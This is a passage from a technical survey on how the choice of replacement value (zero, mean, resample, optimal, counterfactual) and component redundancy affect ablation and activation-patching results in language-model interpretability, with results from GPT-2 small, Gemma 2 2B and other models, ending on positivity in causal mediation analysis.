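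Li and Janson attribute any loss above $g(a^*)$ to spoofing. Neither the optimal constant $a^*$ nor the other replacements contain information about the input, so missing information cannot explain why the others produce higher loss. Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. If the search stops early, the measured loss is somewhat higher than the true minimum.

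Even the minimum can include some spoofing. The best constant often works by making the model hedge between possible inputs, but a constant that does this may not exist, particularly if the component normally conveys strong and exact information. None exists for the readout. Every constant makes it treat all inputs as active or all as inactive, and either way it is wrong on half of them.

### Six replacement values in GPT-2 small

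Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, using the indirect object identification task. In each prompt, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model should continue with that name.

They ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks separately. For counterfactual patching, they replaced the names in the prompt with random ones and kept the rest of the sentence. They also tried a variant of mean ablation that averages over these altered prompts.

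| Replacement | Average loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

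For the median component, the loss under zero ablation was about nine times the loss under optimal ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounted for at least 89% of the loss under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation, and 82% under resampling.

The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ranking of components by importance matches the ranking from counterfactual patching. Zero ablation has the lowest correlation, 0.590, so it changes which components look important as well as how important they look. Mean ablation and resampling match the counterfactual ranking about equally closely, despite their different losses. Optimal ablation matches it most closely, which is some evidence in its favour. But counterfactual patching is itself one of the competing methods, and nobody knew the true ranking.

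### Whether the smallest loss understates use

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance, so it may make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge that this could happen if the constant activates a mechanism the model did not previously use for the task, especially if several routes lead to the same answer. They consider this unlikely on complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That argument is weaker if models contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails.

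The choice of task can also hide a component's role. If a task contains only active inputs, the feature in the readout example is always 8, and any constant above 3 gives a loss of 0. The feature then appears unnecessary, even though the readout would stop firing if the feature fell to 0. Optimal ablation measures only the value of information that varies within the task. Adding inactive inputs would show that the readout depends on the feature, because any constant would then make the readout wrong on half the inputs.

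In GPT-2, the loss from optimal ablation is 88.9% of the loss from counterfactual patching for the median component, but the average loss from optimal ablation is only 12% of the average from counterfactual patching. A minority of components must therefore account for most of the gap. Either counterfactual patching overstated their importance or optimal ablation understated it.

Li and Janson favour the first explanation. Counterfactual patching preserves at least as much information about the input as optimal ablation does, so any extra loss it causes cannot come from deleting information. The argument is sound as far as information goes, but it does not rule out that the optimal constant sometimes activates an otherwise unused route.

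A large optimal loss is therefore much more informative than a small one. If swapping one of the component's ordinary values for another never changed the output on any prompt in the task, any of those values would serve as a constant with a loss of 0. So if even the best constant has a positive loss, moving the component between its ordinary values must change the output on at least some prompts, which is good evidence that the model uses the component. A positive loss under zero ablation doesn't show this, because 0 may not be one of the component's ordinary values. A small optimal loss shows only that the model can perform nearly as well with a constant, and the model may still have used the component.

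### An attention head in Gemma 2 2B

In May 2026, a researcher working alone obtained opposite results from zero and mean ablation on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The experiment studied induction, in which a model predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. The researcher trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 and found one feature that was much more active on prompts with such repeats than on matched controls. It seemed to detect the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase.

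The researcher ablated the attention heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts to find out which head drives the feature. Mean ablation replaced each head's output with its average over the same prompts. The table shows the change in the feature's activation for four heads.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
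| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

After the zero ablations, the researcher had partly drafted an explanation in which head 3 of layer 12 (L12H3) drives the induction feature. But when L12H3 was mean-ablated, the feature became slightly more active instead, and mean-ablating any one head changed the feature by at most about 14%. Mean ablation does not always have the smaller effect, since it changed the feature more than zero ablation did for head 2, where zeroing had almost no effect.

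The researcher's explanation is that later computations respond unpredictably to an output of exactly zero because attention heads never produce one during training. A simpler possibility is that head 3's average output helps the feature reach its usual level, while variations around that average matter little. In that case, the feature depends on head 3, but not on any information in its output that distinguishes one repeated prompt from another.

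Mean ablation also does not establish that head 3 plays no part in detecting repeats. Every prompt contained a repeat, so the head's mean output includes anything it writes in response to repeats in general. Mean ablation could therefore leave part of that signal in place, just as a mean over virology questions keeps whatever marks them as virology. Replacing the head's output with its mean over the matched controls would be a better test, because those prompts lack the repeated pattern.

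A second feature responds more to parallel phrasing than to exact repetition. Zeroing head 6 and mean-ablating it each reduced this feature's activation by about 30%. This shows that mean ablation can reveal a large effect in this setup, which makes the lack of one for head 3 informative. The agreement between the two methods also makes the link between head 6 and the second feature more credible than either result alone.

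The researcher limited the conclusion. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one SAE size. The broad pattern recurred when the researcher retrained the SAE from two other random starting points, but the effect sizes came from a single run. The prompts were artificial, and the experiment did not include resampling. The mean-ablation result could mean that many heads each contribute a little or that backup heads can each do the job alone.

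### A case in which zero and mean ablation agree

Changing the replacement value does not always change the conclusion. In their main experiments, which used zero ablation, Li and Subramani found that ablating the components most important to one task often damaged other tasks about as much. They then repeated the experiments with mean ablation, averaging over altered prompts that keep the format but usually change the correct answer.

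At their main settings, the two replacement methods caused accuracy losses that had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated set. The specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own components are ablated than when another task's are, was small with both methods. Changing the replacement method raised the gap from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points for components selected one way and from 5.4 to 6.9 for components selected the other way.

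For individual neurons, the correlations were lower, at 0.86 and 0.80, and the gaps grew more, from 29.4 to 36.1 points and from 26.8 to 30.7. The largest differences were in two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a task's own neurons with the damage from ablating an equally large random set. For one selection method, changing the replacement value reduced the extra damage from 48% to 39% of the original accuracy in the base model, and from 49% to 36% in the version trained to follow instructions. The neurons contributed to the task under both replacement values, but the measured size of their contribution differed.

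The results were probably more stable here than for head 3 in Gemma partly because Li and Subramani's main conclusions come from comparing two sets of components ablated in the same way. Some of the damage from an unsuitable value therefore cancels out. Averaging the results over many components and tasks probably also helped.

Part of the agreement may arise because the edits destroy the model's ability to answer, and equally destructive edits produce the same score. With one selection method, zero ablation reduced accuracy on addition by 98 to 100 percentage points in four of the five models, almost regardless of which task's components it removed. A correlation between such scores is weak evidence about which value better measures whether the model uses a component.

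### Circuits and stored facts

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to be sufficient for a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still behaves normally. In this test, a replacement value that harms the model's performance counts against the proposed circuit, because it makes the circuit look incomplete.

Li and Janson searched for the best circuits in GPT-2 small under four replacement values. For indirect object identification, with about 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections left intact, the lowest loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

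The replacement value also changed Li and Janson's assessment of a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade circuit's, so the handmade circuit looked nearly optimal. Under the other three methods, smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85% lower, which would suggest that the handmade circuit was poor. They regard this as support for optimal ablation because its result fits the detailed understanding that went into the circuit.

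A 2024 re-examination of published circuits found similar disagreements. One circuit identifies the sport that a famous athlete plays. The original study mean-ablated the connections outside this circuit, but when the re-examination used resampling instead, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the new result does not refute its claim. For a circuit that completes Python documentation in a two-layer model, switching from resampling to mean ablation greatly raised the scores when the test ablated connections.

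Two mean ablations can give different results if they average over different numbers of prompts. The original work on indirect objects reported that its circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. In the re-examination, averaging over about four prompts reproduced this figure, and averaging over larger sets gave higher ones. A likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still resembles those prompts and to some extent pushes the model towards their answers, as a resampled value does.

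The replacement value can also affect where a fact seems to be stored. To study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers disrupt the tokens that name the subject, then restore one part of the network to its original state and measure how much of the lost probability of the right answer returns. Earlier researchers disrupted the subject tokens with random noise. Li and Janson replaced the subject tokens with an optimal constant and compared the two methods on the same prompts.

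Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise, whereas restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Noise therefore made it look as though many layers contribute slightly, while the constant made it look as though a few layers are important. The more localised result is more useful if it is correct, but Li and Janson note that it remains unclear whether such localisation helps with practical tasks like editing a fact.

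### Whether one replacement value is correct

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation gives the unique answer to the question of how well a model could perform, at best, without a component. Their proof supports using optimal ablation only when that is the question being asked. They accept that "importance" has no entirely precise definition and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of it is correct.

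The alternative view is that the replacement value helps define the question. In the indirect-object task, a model has to recognise that a name comes next and then work out which one. Every prompt requires a name, so a mean over these prompts can preserve the first step while removing information needed for the second. Zero ablation can disrupt both. A researcher might therefore choose zero ablation to explain the whole behaviour, or mean ablation to explain only the choice between names. A mean over ordinary web text would disrupt more of the first step than a mean over the task's own prompts, so researchers using mean ablation need to state the reference set to specify their question.

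Evidence for this view comes from tiny transformers that researchers build by translating a known program into weights. An earlier evaluation defined each model's true circuit as the connections needed for full performance under zero ablation, but it tested circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling. Some of the necessary information was the same on every input, so resampling left it intact while zero ablation destroyed it, and the algorithms appeared to miss connections. The 2024 re-examination defined the circuits by resampling as well, and made all three algorithms ablate connections instead of whole components. Each algorithm then recovered the new target circuit perfectly. Much of the apparent failure had come from judging the algorithms against circuits defined by a different ablation method.

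Mean ablation is attractive for explaining differences within a task, because it doesn't measure whatever a component contributes equally to every prompt. Li and Janson also point out that the mean is the optimal constant under squared-error loss if the output depends linearly on the component, with a slope that does not vary with the component's value. But later layers are usually far from linear, and the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice. In the readout example, the mean is above the threshold of 3, so the readout fires on every input.

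Resampling uses only values that the component actually takes, but each value comes from another prompt and may push the model towards that prompt's answer. In the sports experiments, when an ablation removed the model's ability to identify the sport, mean ablation left accuracy at 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Resampling left it at 0% because it favoured a different sport, so the lower score does not mean that resampling deleted more knowledge.

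How much resampling disrupts a model also depends on how similar the prompts are. Li and Janson found a relatively low loss on a task about completing dates, where all prompts share one template and differ only in the subject and the year. The loss was relatively high on a task about identifying indirect objects, where the templates vary and a swapped activation can come from a quite different part of a sentence.

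Zero can be the right neutral value for a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets components to 0 during training so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. In such a model, 0 comes to mean that a component carries no information. Li and Janson caution that retraining a model with dropout changes the model under study and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components.

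In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue for counterfactual patching because it sets components only to values they would actually take and uses a matched input to isolate the distinction the researcher cares about. They acknowledge that the choice of matched input largely defines the task. For instance, if the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the correct name to a random name, not how it produces the correct name at all.

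In one set of tests, circuits found with counterfactual patching generally matched the full model's behaviour better than circuits found with mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same as each other. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 with counterfactual patching, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation, where 0 is best. On the same task in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the advantage nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

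Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual patching to perform best because they also used it to evaluate the circuits. To save computation, they also simplified optimal ablation by fixing the constants before searching for the circuit, whereas Li and Janson's original method adjusts them during the search.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so methods can be compared in a way that does not depend on how components outside the circuit are ablated. The score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. With the same search algorithm, mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual patching 0.73. The differences are small and come from a single model, but counterfactual patching scored lowest here and highest on GPT-2 small, where the test also used counterfactual patching.

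## Experiments on redundancy and interaction between components

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, the result of an ablation depends on how the rest of the model responds. If other components compensate for the ablated one, the capability survives even though the model was using that component. The capability can also decline when the ablated component carried little information about the answer, because other components need a signal from it.

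Both outcomes are possible because the residual stream provides a route around every component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls this route the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass carries what earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer write to the stream. Ablating the head leaves the bypass unchanged.

### Self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first known case of attention heads taking over from ablated ones while working out GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. In this circuit, three heads called name movers copy the recipient's name to the output. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the average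 difference, originally 3.56, by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these as backup name movers.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers can compensate for an ablated layer even in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. This ruled out dropout, which earlier researchers suspected had taught their model to tolerate missing parts, as a general explanation. The study ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and recorded how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's top answer. After attention layers in the middle of the network were ablated, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score.

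Part of this compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. Another part came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If one component adds 1 to the score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the first one's role.

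GPT-2 small contains both kinds of compensation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers to two heads that normally hold back the predicted name. The backup heads instead compensate by attending more to a name when the name mover that would otherwise copy it is missing.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. They also found a cause that involves no other head or MLP layer. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream and reduces this number to $S'$, every remaining contribution grows:

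$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of that. If the ablation removes that contribution and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, so the model appears to do better without the head.

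The replacement value affects how often rescaling amplifies the other components' contributions. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, this happened on 100% of tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. A small drop after zero ablation can therefore be partly due to the residual stream's smaller norm, so it is weak evidence that another component holds the same information.

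### Patching in two directions

Counterfactual patching can start from either of two matched inputs. The model answers the clean input correctly, and the corrupted input changes a detail so that it no longer supports that answer. In *noising*, the researcher copies a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. In *denoising*, the researcher copies the clean value into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

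*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that a drop under noising indicates that a component is necessary, and a recovery under denoising indicates that it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two tiny circuits to show that these tests can disagree. In each circuit, components A and B are both 1 on the clean input $x$ and 0 on the corrupted input $x^*$. The table shows the output after patching only A, the mediator $M$.

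| Circuit | $Y(x, M(x))$ | $Y(x, M(x^*))$ | $Y(x^*, M(x))$ | $Y(x^*, M(x^*))$ | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, noising A has no effect because B is still on, so a researcher who tried only noising would miss both components. In the AND circuit, denoising A has no effect because B is still off. Backup heads resemble OR circuits, while two heads form something like an AND circuit when one reads the other's output.

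### The interaction inside a patching result

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE) and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The difference, NIE − PIE, is the mediated interaction (INT). It equals the component's effect when the bypass carries the clean input minus its effect when the bypass carries the corrupted input. INT is −1 for the OR circuit and +1 for the AND circuit. Computing it takes four forward passes, but noising already requires three of them (one on each input and one patched run), so INT requires one more patched run per component.

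To find what limits its size, let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where the component writes, into the output. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted values, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for the bypass. If the corrupted stream is $z^*$, the four passes evaluate $\Psi$ at $z^*$, $z^* + \delta_M$, $z^* + \delta_B$ and $z^* + \delta_M + \delta_B$, the corners of a parallelogram $P$. Moving along one side changes the component, and moving along the other changes the bypass:

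$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z^* + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = [g(1,1) - g(0,1)] - [g(1,0) - g(0,0)] = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt$$

The mixed derivative measures how much the effect of moving the component changes as the bypass moves. By the chain rule it equals $\delta_M^\top \nabla^2\Psi\,\delta_B$, where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of $\Psi$. This gives the bound:

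$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear between the four points, or if the component or its bypass does not change between the inputs. In six GPT-2 heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched value from its clean to its corrupted level and found that the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

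They state the bound for a value taken from another input, but the same algebra works for a constant $m$. The four runs then give the difference between two controlled direct effects, $\mathrm{CDE}(M(x)) - \mathrm{CDE}(m)$. For a feature whose direction has length 1, $\|\delta_M\|$ becomes $|M(x) - m|$. For the earlier virus feature, writing −20 instead of 0 therefore raises the limit to at least three and a half times its value. The larger parallelogram contains the smaller one, so the maximum curvature cannot decrease. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual interaction at −20 may be small.

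### How much the rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in several models by NIE and by PIE, then measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean interaction made no difference to the order.

| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
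| Indirect object identification, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, first year's ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, first year's ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

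The correlation is high when the two prompts are nearly the same, as expected from the bound, because the component and its bypass then change little. The two indirect-object results from GPT-2 small make a good comparison because only the corrupted prompt differs. A researcher who reports negligible interaction has therefore shown it only for the pair of prompts tested.

Interaction is also rare in the tiny transformers that researchers compile from known programs. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and pair of inputs. The compiler gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different variables are mostly additive. A circuit-finding method that performs well on these models may still miss components in an ordinary language model.

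### Individual heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues had independently worked out the roles of heads in the indirect-object circuit, so the interactions can be compared with those roles. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect that "John" appears twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". Two negative name movers counteract the name movers' effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt.

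| Head and role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6, name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10, backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5, detects the repeat | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6, S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7, negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

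Copying L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head, but replacing its output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Replacing L9H6's output in a clean run even improves the model's performance. Ranking heads by noising alone would therefore put L9H6, the second-strongest name mover, near the bottom.

The heads that detect the repeat have the opposite problem. Every name in the corrupted prompt is different, so a signal about a repeated name is almost useless to the rest of the model, and denoising L5H5 does almost nothing. Yet replacing its output in a clean run lowers the metric by more than one point. All nine heads that detect the repeat are among the 26 heads with the highest NIE, but only one is among the 26 with the highest PIE.

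Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret a negative INT alongside a positive PIE as a sign of backup compensation. This interpretation needs some care because INT covers every nonlinear step after the head, including the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda describe. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, PIE varied across prompts by more than the size of its average.

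### Replacement values without a matching input

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces this average, so PIE and INT are undefined for it. Both quantities compare the clean input with a particular corrupted input $x^*$, so the replacement must be $M(x^*)$, the component's value on that input. Researchers can still use mean ablation to measure a controlled direct effect or a drop in score, but they cannot split that drop into PIE and INT.

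The same is true of clamping an SAE feature to −20, since no input makes the feature negative. But an SAE feature is 0 on most inputs, so a researcher can choose a matched prompt on which it is inactive. If the edit changes only that feature, zero ablation is then identical to counterfactual patching, and PIE and INT are both defined.

### Why a null result does not show disuse

A feature may be in use even if ablating it leaves the answers unchanged, because later layers may have compensated. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more likely to be robust to ablation. The compensation is usually partial, however, so ablating an important component often still has some effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if later layers compensate for 70% of a large contribution, the remaining 30% is usually visible.

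The matched prompt can also cause an experiment to miss a component. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) denoised GPT-2 small's heads one at a time after changing the second mention of the repeated name, and missed most of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the first mentions of the two names, almost every variant of their method found all three.

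A feature can also shape the model's internal computation without changing its final answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway.

Mueller found something similar in Pythia 70M, a small language model. A circuit based on features' effects on the output included a feature that continues lists of numbers, but none of the earlier features that feed into it. Measuring effects on this feature instead revealed detectors for individual numbers and for increasing sequences. The null result at the output therefore did not show that the model wasn't using these detectors.

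### Why a large effect does not locate the knowledge

L8H6 has the largest NIE of any head, but its PIE is slightly below zero. It is an S-inhibition head, and Wang and colleagues found that these heads transmit two signals about the repeated name, its identity and its position, and that position matters more. L8H6 therefore mainly helps the model avoid the wrong name, while other heads copy the right one. Like the gate in the earlier example, a virology feature could support the answers without containing the facts.

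A large PIE does not show where the knowledge is stored either, because a late component's clean value already contains the results of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, although the neuron cannot produce it without the head's output. The same caution applies to the bird features that Jang and colleagues copied from the original image classifier.

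### Ablating components in groups

The natural remedy for redundancy is to ablate the suspected backups together. Let $D(A)$ be the amount by which ablating component A lowers the output on the clean input. For two components,

$$D(A, B) = D(A) + D(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A, B)$$

where xINT is the cross-interaction between them. It is defined for mean and zero ablation as well, because every run uses the clean input. In the OR circuit, ablating either component has no effect but ablating both costs 1, so xINT is +1. In the AND circuit, either ablation alone already costs 1 and so do both together, so xINT is −1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT.

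Vaidyanathan and colleagues found redundancy of this kind in a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Mean-ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and mean-ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This excess, called the cross-interaction, was nearly the same with resampling, at 0.194.

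Zhang and Nanda saw a similar pattern when restoring facts in GPT-2 XL. Denoising several neighbouring MLP layers together typically produced a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, or that patching a whole group stops corrupted information from passing between its layers.

Joint ablation can also correct a conclusion drawn from ablating single heads. Four of the eight backup name movers behave much like ordinary name movers, and all four have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work. But for three of them, the effect of ablation hardly changes once the name movers are also ablated. The effect increases most clearly for other backup heads, such as L10H2, where it rises from +0.05 to +0.31, and L11H2, which switches from harming the answer (−0.36)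 to helping it (+0.24).

Larger groups do not always cause more damage. Using counterfactual patching, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the circuit with the rest of the model's heads:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. The other heads help the model choose the right name while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one once the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

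The intact model's logit difference was about 3.56. Ablating all 144 heads leaves the model with almost no preference between the names, while ablating only the circuit leaves it favouring the wrong name by more than 1 logit. Much of the extra fall from ablating only the circuit comes from the remaining heads, which contribute to the wrong answer, so it does not mean that this smaller ablation removed more information about the answer.

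To check whether their circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the model did much better, it contained backups that the circuit lacked. The circuit's 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they tried a small selection. Random subsets and groups based on the heads' roles revealed no serious gap, but a search that added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The sets it found usually mixed heads with different roles, so a researcher would have had little reason to ablate them together.

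SAE features form many more combinations. If 300 features are active on a token, there are about 45,000 pairs and $2^{300}$ possible groups. A researcher can ablate the pairs and some larger groups chosen in advance, but if the capability survives every test, a backup outside the tested groups could still be responsible.

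## Replacement values the model never produces

If a component never takes the replacement value, or never takes it alongside the model's other activations, the edited model runs in a state that no input would produce. Its behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally works. In mediation analysis, the positivity condition excludes such cases. This problem is separate from those caused by backup components and interactions, which complicate an ablation even if the component often takes the replacement value.

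### Positivity for each kind of effect

Epidemiologists estimate effects from people who happened to have particular combinations of exposure and mediator. To find out how well Pearl's drug works when every patient takes aspirin, they need data on both treated and untreated patients who take aspirin. If no untreated patient takes aspirin, the average outcome for that combination is undefined.

Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, give the condition for controlled, natural and interventional effects. Let $C$ stand for background characteristics, such as age, that the analyst adjusts for. A controlled direct effect at level $m$ requires that, in every group $c$ that exists in the population, both exposures can occur and $m$ can occur under each of them:

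$$P(X = x \mid C = c) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P(M = m \mid X = x, C = c) > 0$$

Natural effects use the term $Y(x, M(x^*))$, which pairs one exposure with the mediator levels that occur under the other. Both exposures must again be possible in every group, and every level that occurs under $x^*$ must also be possible under $x$:

$$P(M = m \mid X = x, C = c) > 0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad P(M = m \mid X = x^*, C = c) > 0$$

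This condition can hold for some effects but not others. Suppose untreated patients take zero or one aspirin tablet, while treated patients take zero, one or two. The natural direct and natural indirect effects both combine treatment with untreated doses, and some treated patients take each of those doses. The pure indirect effect combines no treatment with treated doses, but no untreated patient takes two tablets. The data therefore support estimates of the first two effects but not the third.

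Interventional effects are defined by replacing each person's mediator value with a random draw from people who share the same background. Suppose the exposure also changes a third variable $L$, such as stress, that affects both the mediator and the outcome. The draw may then give someone a mediator value that never occurs at their stress level. To rule this out, $P(M = m \mid X = x, L = l, C = c)$ must be above zero for every value $m$ that the draw can produce and every $l$ that occurs in the group.

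### Structural and chance violations

A combination can be missing from a dataset because it is impossible or because the sample happens to lack it. In Pearl's contraceptive example, where pregnancy is the mediator, including men in the study would violate positivity structurally. No statistical method can supply the missing outcomes, so the researcher has to exclude men or ask a different question. If the sample contained no pregnant women aged 41, the violation would be due to chance, and the researcher could reasonably extrapolate from women of similar ages.

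Chatton and colleagues illustrate the distinction with 6,224 university students, of whom 1,175 had been exposed to violence in childhood. The outcome is violence towards a partner and the mediator is religious involvement, which the analysis fixes at its highest level. Their algorithm splits the sample into subgroups and flags any in which that level is rarer than a threshold based on the sample size. It flagged 14 subgroups, 13 of them among the exposed students. In one subgroup of 57 exposed students whose parents both had below-average education, 2% were highly religious, just below the 2.1% threshold.

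The algorithm cannot determine why a combination is rare. Chatton and colleagues judged that these violations were not structural, because students can be highly religious whatever their parents' education. They then used a method that extrapolates over the gaps. For natural effects, the algorithm confirmed violations in only one of the two directions, so they preferred to estimate the effects that use the other direction.

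### Interventions that stay within the possible range

Positivity is easier to satisfy if the intervention changes how often each level occurs instead of fixing one level for everyone. *Nonparametric Causal Mediation Analysis for Stochastic Interventional (In)direct Effects* (Hejazi, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) applies such stochastic interventions to the exposure. One lowers each person's exposure by a fixed amount, unless the result would fall below the lowest level possible for similar people. Another, exponential tilting, multiplies the probability of each level $a$ by $e^{\delta a}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

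Both interventions satisfy positivity for the exposure by design. A level with probability zero keeps probability zero after any amount of tilting. Hejazi and colleagues must still assume positivity for the mediator, because their method draws the mediator from a distribution that might include levels some people cannot have.

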